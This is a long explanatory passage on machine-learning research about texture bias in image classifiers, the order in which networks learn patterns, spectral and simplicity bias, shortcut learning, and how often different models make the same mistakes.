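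Later versions use stronger attacks during training, and some add large numbers of synthetic images. Of the networks for which Salvatore and colleagues give exact figures, the best, published in 2023, has a robust accuracy of 71.07% on CIFAR-10, while a standard network scores 0%. The best network still misclassifies nearly three pictures in ten, either from the start or after a change that most people would not notice. These figures are for tiny pictures in ten classes and changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, and attacks stronger than those in the standard set could lower the 71.07%.

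## Texture bias in image classifiers

Many image classifiers give texture far more weight than people do. People can easily see texture, unlike the faint patterns behind many adversarial examples. When a picture shows the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin, most people call it a cat, while a standard convolutional network classifies it as an elephant. Since 2018, many researchers have treated this texture bias as a basic difference between human and machine vision. They still disagree about whether it comes from the design of the networks, their training or the test used to measure it.

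### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) compared people with four convolutional networks (CNNs) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first removed texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings, which reduced the networks' accuracy much more than people's. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have done worse just because drawings were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made pictures that had the statistics of natural images but conflicting shape and texture cues.

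The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, from 16 everyday categories. All four networks classified every one of these correctly. The researchers then combined each pair of object photograph and texture picture by *style transfer*, which adjusts an image until its activations in a trained network match those of the photograph and the correlations between its features match those of the texture picture. Matching the activations preserves the layout, while the correlations don't depend on where in the image the features occur. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images.

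People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The table covers only answers that matched one of the two cues.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks lean towards texture, though AlexNet does so only slightly.

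Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet allows networks to succeed without learning overall shape. BagNets are convolutional networks whose units each respond to only a small patch of the image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet still had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When trained and tested on these pictures, the same BagNet design scored only 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

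Training on the repainted pictures raised the ResNet-50's share of shape answers in the cue-conflict test from 22% to 81%. The network also became more robust to almost every kind of image distortion except blur. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both sets and finishing on the ordinary one brought accuracy back up to 76.7%.

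### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The usual summary of a cue-conflict test is the shape-bias score:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of images the network assigns to the shape's category, and n_t the number it assigns to the texture's. The score ignores images assigned to neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that very different networks can therefore get the same score. A network that assigns 8% of images to the shape's category and 2% to the texture's scores 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. One that assigns 80% and 20% also scores 80/(80 + 20) = 0.8, although it recognises each cue ten times as often.

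The score can also rise with little improvement in recognising shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) compared a ResNet-50 trained on labelled pictures with one trained to recognise how far a picture was rotated. Both were given new output layers for the test. The first network identified the shape in 13.5% of images and the texture in 48.2%, for a score of 21.9%. The second identified the shape in 14.2% and the texture in 29.8%, for a score of 32.3%. Nearly all of the ten-point rise came from the second network identifying fewer textures.

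### Cropping, colour and blur

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained networks on pictures whose shape and texture indicated different answers, with one or the other counted as correct. The fairest comparison used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large copy of another, so the two cues differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. AlexNet also needed fewer examples and less time to learn the large letter than the small ones.

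This suggested that something in ordinary ImageNet training favours texture. One possible cause was random cropping, a standard form of data augmentation (altering training pictures to add variety). It shows the network a random part of each picture, sometimes only 8% of its area. A crop that small often cuts off most of a dog's outline but leaves plenty of fur. Cropping from the centre instead raised the ResNet-50's shape-bias score from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the other three networks' scores also rose.

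Other kinds of augmentation had larger effects in combination. Starting from the same ResNet-50, with random crops, Hermann and colleagues added one change after another:

| Training, each row adding to the one before | Shape-bias score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
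| Distortions applied to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

In this case the network did get better at naming shapes, from 11.7% of the images to 38.3%, while its texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. But its ordinary accuracy also fell, by 5.5 points.

The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, a method that trains a network to represent altered copies of a picture similarly, scored 37.0%. A network trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so the alterations explain SimCLR's result better than its objective does. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions, also changed the score little, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

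Probes showed that the networks encoded shape even when it did not determine their answers. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape's category 77.9% of the time and the texture's 65.6%. At a similar point in ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Probes identified shape less accurately closer to the output of both networks, so part of the bias arises from how the final layers use their input.

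### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the test with cue-conflict images. First, the "texture" also carries colour and fragments of shape. Second, style transfer covers the background as well as the object with texture, which favours texture in any network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. Third, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards choosing by shape.

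They also argued that the cue a network follows when cues conflict need not be the one it depends on in ordinary photographs. To measure dependence, they weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and calculated how much of the original accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted global shape, and doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges reduced texture. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons.

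| Share of original accuracy kept | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| EfficientNet, another convolutional design | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% |
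| ViT, a vision transformer | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures to captions | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

A network that classified by texture alone should keep most of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, because the shuffle leaves the texture inside each piece intact. The standard ResNet-50 keeps only 28% of its accuracy, so it does not classify by texture alone. The newer training recipe more than doubles that percentage without changing the design. EfficientNet keeps 24%, which suggests that newer training does not help every design equally.

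It is harder to conclude that ResNet-50 relies more on local shape than on texture, because the measure also reflects how well a person or network can use the information that remains. People keep more of their accuracy than ResNet-50 in all three conditions, and it would be odd to infer that they rely less on every cue. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the filter leaves some texture behind and that shuffling creates artificial block edges. Newer training recipes may also prepare networks for such altered images, since some cover up parts of the training images.

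The comparison between fields is stronger evidence about the source of the behaviour, because all the networks used the same design, ResNet-50. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape, those trained on medical images were more sensitive to colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the other two groups did.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply destroy more information than smoothing. They estimated the damage with a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements, using the ratio

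J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J after the change / J before it

For example, if blurring reduces J from 2 to 1, the damage is 0.5. The researchers reduced texture with a Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by bending the picture. At equal estimated damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

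However, besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues replaced the earlier study's shuffling with bending. At the fixed settings they used before matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy to blurring than to bending. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy when images were blurred and 72% when they were bent. The choice of transformation therefore seems to explain at least part of the reversal. Burgert and colleagues found that a Gaussian blur harms shape more than their own filter does, so some of the accuracy lost to blurring may reflect lost shape.

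### Whether the conflicting cues are recognisable

Kim and colleagues showed the cue-conflict images to 88 people and asked them to name the shape in some and the texture in others. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have strongly preferred shape in 2018 partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

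Convolutional networks also did poorly when Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, naming the shape in only 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. Restricting the choice to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. The shape-bias score calculated from these averages is 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set, even though the networks and pictures are the same.

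The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images with cleaner shapes and textures. Ten categories have distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. People agreed much more often, with kappas of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks correctly named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures when they could choose from all labels.

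The benchmark scores each cue separately, by where the network ranks the correct label. First place scores 1, second 1/2 and hundredth 1/100, and the average is the network's sensitivity to that cue. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the texture and shape sensitivities. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a nearly balanced texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

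Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately also changes how earlier results are interpreted. Adversarial training appeared to increase shape preference on cue-conflict images, but REFINED-BIAS found no significant change in preference and no increase in sensitivity to either cue. Storing a network's numbers at lower precision also raised the cue-conflict score, even as accuracy fell, but the new measure showed that the network became less sensitive to both cues. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

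REFINED-BIAS does not completely replace a conflict test. A network may recognise an hourglass from its shape and a strawberry from its surface, but this does not show which cue it would use for an object with both. Kim and colleagues also judged the benchmark partly by whether its results matched their expectations about training methods, and those expectations could be wrong.

### Is convolution to blame?

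*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. This is hard to test with natural photographs, because texture may be the more useful cue in them. Kayyam therefore used tiny pictures of striped squares and dotted circles, varied in size and position, in which shape and texture each predict the label perfectly. If a network prefers texture in this task, it cannot be because texture predicts the label more accurately.

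Networks trained on 5,000 of these pictures classified new ones almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the answers followed the texture. Networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed. Kayyam attributes this to the small patches that convolutional units respond to and to *pooling*, which summarises neighbouring activations and discards their exact positions. On this view, training on altered pictures can change a network's answers without teaching it to represent overall shape. The accompanying paper, *Position*, adds that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments rather than the relations between an object's parts. That would fit the shuffling test, where ResNet-50 could recognise most objects from large pieces but not from small ones.

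*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) independently supports part of this argument. It tests networks on pairs of pictures generated from the same 16 square pieces, arranged in one way to show a wolf, for example, and in another to show an elephant. A pair counts as correct only if the network names both objects correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get about 1.2% of pairs right (1/9 × 1/9). An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias on the cue-conflict test but had little or no effect on this score.

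Kayyam's own comparison, however, shows that texture bias does not require convolution. The study included a fully connected network, which has neither small patches nor pooling, and a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture. Like the convolutional network, both did better with texture alone than with shape alone. A fourth network, a convolutional one that keeps only its strongest activations, gave more shape answers on the squares and circles, so a change in design can shift the balance. However, this improvement did not carry over to textured digits and clothes.

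A more likely explanation is that texture was easier to learn in this task. Stripes and dots repeat throughout an object, so almost any part of it reveals the class, whereas distinguishing a small square from a small circle depends on a few pixels at the corners. Networks often learn the easier of two equally reliable cues, which is called shortcut learning. Kayyam agrees that networks favour easy features but attributes this to the design, objective and optimiser together. Separating these explanations would require making the textures fainter until each cue was equally easy to learn alone, then repeating the conflict test. The study did not test the designs Kayyam recommends, such as networks with feedback connections, so it cannot show that they would fix the problem.

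### Transformers and vision-language models

Newer models often make better use of shape, but a transformer design does not guarantee this. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, the ViT was about as robust to shuffling small pieces of the image as the ResNet-50 with newer training, while CLIP nearly matched people. Jiang and colleagues found that five transformers kept an average of about 84% of their accuracy under both blurring and bending, compared with 68% and 72% for the convolutional networks. That comparison does not isolate the effect of design, because one of the five transformers was CLIP, whose training also differed.

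The anagram test allows a better comparison because two of the models tested were transformers of the same size and design, ViT-B/16. One was trained on labels and scored 23.6%. The other, SigLIP, was trained to match pictures to text and scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were similar, at 76.4% and 75.0% respectively. The training data and objective both differed, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the 54-point gap, but the models' design cannot explain it.

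Design still limits what training can achieve. BagNets, which cannot relate distant parts of a picture, scored at most 5.5% on the anagrams. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, scored 61.1%. Its score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues let a middle layer combine information only from nearby patches, while blocking nearby patches instead had little effect. DINOv2 therefore depends on long-range connections, although the supervised ViT-B/16 also has them and uses them less.

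Several other studies from 2026 also find shape-based processing in transformers. Kim and colleagues found a clear shape preference in all the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models they tested, while cue-conflict images gave no consistent result for OpenCLIP. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes that separate objects from backgrounds still worked on most models after the researchers replaced textures at random, whether the models were trained with labels, without labels or with text.

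*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found that standard image networks still mostly followed texture in a small cue-conflict test, while guidance from language during training moved them towards shape. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) found that three vision transformers represented textures similarly to one another but not to a convolutional network. The transformers also predicted people's texture recognition better than the convolutional network did. A network's design may therefore affect how it represents texture, but this comparison included only one convolutional network.

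General-purpose chatbots that accept images can have trouble recognising shapes even when they describe scenes well. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models including GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of three panels contained the same abstract shape as a fourth. Most scored above 90% when the shapes were plain white on black and not rotated. When the shapes were rotated and both shape and background had random textures, accuracy fell to between 55% and 79%, while people scored close to 100%. Familiar outlines, such as those of people or cars, were easier. A small network trained for the task solved it. The chatbots tested are now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

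### A regularity that depends on training

The four networks from 2018 were trained separately, but all on ImageNet, so their agreement alone cannot show whether the bias comes from the data or from their convolutional design. Experiments that changed one factor at a time are more informative. Changing the training images or the augmentation could make a texture-biased ResNet-50 shape-biased, while replacing its convolutions with attention hardly changed the score. Knowing which images a classifier learned from, and how its developers cropped and altered them, is probably more useful for predicting texture bias than knowing whether it is convolutional.

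Interpreting the size of the bias requires knowing which test was used, since changing the set of allowed labels alone can move the score from 16% to 40%. Comparisons between networks on the same test are more reliable, but only if they report shape and texture accuracy separately. The advantage of models trained on pictures and text over an ordinary ResNet-50 is one of the more dependable findings, because it appears with both shuffled photographs and anagrams. Whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relies more on texture or on local shape is unsettled, because the answer depends on the method used to remove each cue.

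## Which patterns networks learn first

Texture bias may arise because texture is often easier to learn than shape. For this to explain why so many networks share the bias, the same patterns must be easy for different networks to learn. Experiments that follow networks through training suggest that this is mostly the case.

### A common order of examples

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random seeds. At many points during training, they calculated the share of copies that classified each image correctly.

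Suppose ten networks are each 60% accurate. If their successes were unrelated, about six of the ten would get a typical image right. If they all learned the images in the same order, all ten would get the same 60% right. The ResNet-50s were much closer to the second case throughout training.

To compare designs, Hacohen and colleagues averaged each image's share over all of training, so images learned early score high. The scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50s correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another convolutional design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, although AlexNet's final error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Groups of networks trained on different random portions of a dataset also learned images in nearly the same order.

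The common order disappeared on two artificial tasks: sorting striped patches into overlapping classes by angle and colour, and separating two heavily overlapping clouds of points. It also disappeared when the researchers gave animal photographs random labels. The networks still memorised every label, but each in its own order. Gradient descent alone is therefore not enough to produce a common order.

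The order does not depend on the data alone. AdaBoost, which adds up simple classifiers one at a time, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. This is evidence against the idea that every learner starts with the most typical images, although AdaBoost was much less accurate than the networks and was the only alternative tested.

Language models' predictions also come to resemble simple statistics before more complex ones. An *n*-gram model predicts a word from how often it followed the previous *n* − 1 words in a body of text, and a one-word model uses only the word's overall frequency. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared such models with more than 1,400 snapshots of language models in training. The language models' predictions first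 came to resemble word frequencies, then two-word statistics, and so on up to five words. This happened in transformers and in two designs that carry a running memory through the text, Mamba and RWKV. When all three designs were trained on the same text in the same order, their word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more from the 80th training step onwards. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, however, with fewer than 170 million weights.

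Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked at skills instead of word statistics. They gave 91 simple tasks to ten models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, and noted when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. Copying came early, translation later and multi-step arithmetic later still. The rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 even for two models trained on very different data, one mostly on code and the other mostly on ordinary text.

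The result depends on how one defines learning a skill. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They argue that this second measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach a fraction of a poor score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the first measure ranks every task that a model never mastered joint last, so some of the agreement may only show that certain tasks were too hard for all the models.

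### Slow waves before fast ones

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. "Frequency" here means how quickly the correct output changes as the input changes, not how much fine detail a picture contains. Suppose a network has to learn the sum of a slow wave and a fast one:

target(z) = sin(2π·5z) + sin(2π·50z)

As z goes from 0 to 1, the slow wave completes 5 cycles and the fast wave 50. Training then proceeds roughly as follows:

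1. The network's output starts out nearly flat, so its error contains both waves.
2. Changing one weight slightly raises or lowers the output over a fairly wide stretch of z. The slow wave's error has the same sign over much of that stretch, so its contributions to the gradient add up. The fast wave's error keeps changing sign, so its contributions mostly cancel.
3. Gradient descent therefore changes the weights mainly in ways that reduce the slow error, and the output begins to follow the slow wave.
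4. The small contributions from the fast wave accumulate over many more steps, and the weights grow large enough to produce its steep rises and falls.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, derived the effect for ReLU networks. The speed at which the error at frequency *k* changes is the product of two factors:

(effect of the weights on the output at frequency k) × (speed at which the weights change)

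The second factor is the same for every frequency. The first factor shrinks at least as fast as 1/*k* at high frequencies, so the limit for a wave of frequency 50 is about a tenth of the limit for one of frequency 5.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a related result in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, using a standard approximation for very wide networks. In this approximation, the error splits into components that each shrink at their own rate, and the fraction of each that remains after some time is e^(−rate × time). If the slow wave's error has a rate of 1 and the fast wave's has a rate of 0.1, then after 3 units of time 5% of the slow wave's error remains, compared with 74% of the fast wave's. The fast wave's error takes 30 units to fall to 5%.

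Rahaman and colleagues tested which frequencies a six-layer network learns first, using a target made of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. They also added noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Low-frequency noise reduced accuracy on new digits, while high-frequency noise hardly affected the best accuracy reached during training, because the network learned the real pattern before it fitted the noise.

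*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) reports that spectral bias also occurs in ordinary image classifiers. But in its experiments, changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the images of each class. A slowly varying function therefore does not always generalise best.

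### Simplicity bias and shortcuts

Simplicity bias is a broader term for favouring simple patterns over complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong this bias can be by stacking two pictures in each image. Images in one class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and images in the other had a handwritten 1 above a lorry. A network could identify the class from the digit, the vehicle or both.

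Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional designs on 50,000 such images. When they replaced the digit in each test image with one drawn at random from either class, accuracy fell to chance. Replacing the vehicles in the same way had no effect. Yet the vehicles were learnable, since one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

In other experiments, the inputs were lists of numbers, and Shah and colleagues measured a pattern's complexity by the number of straight pieces needed to form the boundary between classes. Networks used a single one-piece pattern and none of the 249 more complex ones, even when the simple pattern was only 95% reliable and each complex one was perfectly reliable. As a result, they misclassified 5% of the test examples, which shows that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even on new data of the same kind as the training data.

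Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not the rule people intended. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling swans from bears by colour, which fails on polar bears. Texture may be another shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem as hard as vision is probably a shortcut, and uses small networks to look for one. If a small network succeeds on a task that should be too hard for it, the dataset probably contains a shortcut that larger networks could also use.

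Networks may ignore complex patterns completely only when the data is artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. With less artificial images, probes could still recover an object's shape from the activations of networks that classified mostly by texture.

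### Optimiser, design or data

Researchers disagree about where these preferences come from. Many have credited stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that the main cause is present before training, because randomly chosen weights are far more likely to produce a given simple function than a given complex one.

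They studied networks with seven on/off inputs and one on/off output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity *K* by how far a computer could compress its list of outputs. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity *K*, so a learner that picked functions at random would nearly always get a complex one. But the chance that random weights produce a particular function falls off as roughly 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels this growth:

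chance of getting some function of complexity K ≈ 2ᴷ × 2⁻ᴷ = constant

With a slightly weaker preference for simple functions, complex ones would still be more likely overall. If each function of complexity K had probability 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 60 would together be about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing starting weights from a wider range, then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors. On the other 64, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the target was simple, so SGD did not make up for the difference. Widening the range also reduced accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that SGD alone does not explain generalisation. However, the range of starting weights is as much a training setting as part of the design,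 and Mingard and colleagues accept that optimisers may add useful biases of their own, especially in large models.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the optimiser's bias is not needed for generalisation at all. What a learner needs is a *soft inductive bias*, meaning that it can represent almost any function but prefers simple ones. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms, trained to minimise

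misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

Here *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of *x*ʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 10, a coefficient of 1 adds 10 to the penalty on *x* but 100,000 on *x*⁵. The polynomial will fit points on a straight line with a straight line, and will use higher terms only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson argues that in large networks, simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly. As evidence, he cites work in which researchers picked weights at random until some fitted the training data, and found that these generalised about as well as trained ones.

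Later work supports this only under certain conditions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved, for a simplified model called matrix factorisation, that good solutions dominate when a network is deep relative to its width, but not when it is wide relative to its depth, in which case gradient descent is necessary. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compared SGD with random sampling in three designs and found that SGD's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

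These results concern which solution a network ends up with, but they do not explain the order in which it learns, since random sampling has no order. An experiment by Rahaman and colleagues suggests the two are connected. Small random changes to a trained network's weights damaged the fast waves in its output much more than the slow ones, so a smaller share of the possible weight settings probably produces fast waves.

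The optimiser can affect the order in which networks learn patterns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that changes strong and weak directions in a weight matrix by similar amounts. SGD learned features one by one, strongest first, while Muon learned them all at the same rate. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) found that with small batches, noise makes Muon learn features one at a time too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam, the usual optimiser for many networks, has less simplicity bias than SGD.

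*The Rich and the Simple* found that Adam's weaker simplicity bias helped on data with misleading correlations, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* found a case where optimisers with a simplicity bias did better. Both can be right, because the misleading pattern may be simpler or more complex than the intended one. Hacohen and colleagues found the same order of learning with several optimisers, but their work predates Muon.

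The data may matter most. *Position* (the 2026 paper on training dynamics) describes evidence that networks first learn the average of each class, then how pairs of inputs vary together, then more complicated statistics. It raises the possibility that networks just favour the most common patterns, and that these happen to be simple in natural data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) shows that data can at least change the timing. Repeating or rephrasing difficult examples made a language model learn easy and difficult features at more similar speeds and lowered its error on new text.

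How often a pattern occurs cannot easily explain the results with the stacked pictures, because every image contained both a digit and a vehicle. Zeros look more alike than cars do, however, so the digit's exact pattern may have recurred more often. Settling this would require an experiment that varies how often a pattern occurs while keeping its complexity fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers seldom manipulate training data this way at realistic scale because of the cost.

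### When networks should share a shortcut

If networks favour simple patterns, two networks should rely on the same shortcut when both training sets contain it and it is simpler than the intended rule. They should behave differently from each other if only one training set contains the shortcut, or if no pattern is clearly simpler than the others.

The stacked pictures fit the first half of this prediction, since all four designs relied on the digit. The first half also helps to explain why attacks transfer between networks. On the lists of numbers, three quite different designs were vulnerable to essentially the same perturbation, which changed almost nothing but the simplest pattern. Networks learned the complex patterns after Shah and colleagues removed the simple one from the training data, which fits the second half. The random-label experiment fits too, because no simple rule could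 predict those labels and the networks memorised them in different orders.

The amount of data may also determine whether two networks share a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest total description of a rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.05. The intended rule saves 0.25 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total description only after 900 / 0.25 = 3,600 examples. A network trained on 1,000 examples should therefore use the shortcut, and one trained on 10,000 should use the intended rule. More data can also do harm in this theory, because it can make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

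Real networks may be slower to switch than predicted. Those that relied on the 95% reliable pattern had enough data to learn the perfectly reliable ones in isolation, but did not use them. The prediction also does not account for the possibility that networks trained with different optimisers learn different patterns from the same data.

A more basic difficulty is that the prediction needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on what networks learn first. Counting straight pieces works for lists of numbers, and compression works for functions of seven inputs, but neither can rank the patterns in a photograph or a paragraph. For natural data, researchers often call a pattern simple because networks learned it early, and then its early learning is not evidence of a simplicity bias.

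## Mistakes and answers that different models share

If networks learn much the same patterns in much the same order, they should also make much the same mistakes once trained. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers and, more recently, on language models. The result matters in practice because people use one model to check another, or ask several models the same question and trust the majority answer.

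### Image classifiers that fail on the same pictures

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with people using kappa, a measure of chance-corrected agreement that they called error consistency. On cue-conflict images, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, a network with internal loops that its designers modelled on the primate visual system, agreed no better with people (0.066) but had a kappa of 0.711 with the ResNet-50. The highest kappa between any two networks was 0.793, between a 121-layer DenseNet and an 18-layer ResNet on line drawings.

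Texture bias could account for part of this, because networks that answer "elephant" where people see a cat will all be wrong on the same pictures. However, the networks also agreed with one another more than people did on line drawings and silhouettes, which contain little texture.

As with texture bias, the networks were all trained on ImageNet, so the data alone could explain their agreement. The size of the effect is also disputed, because the 2025 work on decision variable correlation found much lower kappas between networks. The gap between networks and people seems better established. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to earlier results, the intervals of individual networks overlapped, but people still agreed with each other more than with the networks. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas from 0.15 to 0.45 between newer vision models and people. These are higher than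 the earlier figures, but they come from different pictures, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed.

### The same wrong answer

Kappa ignores which wrong answers two models gave, so Kim, Garg and colleagues used a stricter measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Using answers from two public leaderboards, they counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

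| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because a Helm question has three wrong options, while most HuggingFace questions have nine.

Having the same developer explains little of this agreement. In a regression on the HuggingFace data, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and having the same base design raised it by 7.6. On Helm, the developer effect was 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same wrong answer on Helm about 60% of the time, and the regression predicts 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the same increase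 in accuracy raises agreement from about 40% to 45%.

Models from different developers can still share ancestry. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. For comparison, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which builds on a close relative of the other, matched 97% of the time. Two unrelated models seem very unlikely to agree more often than those two.

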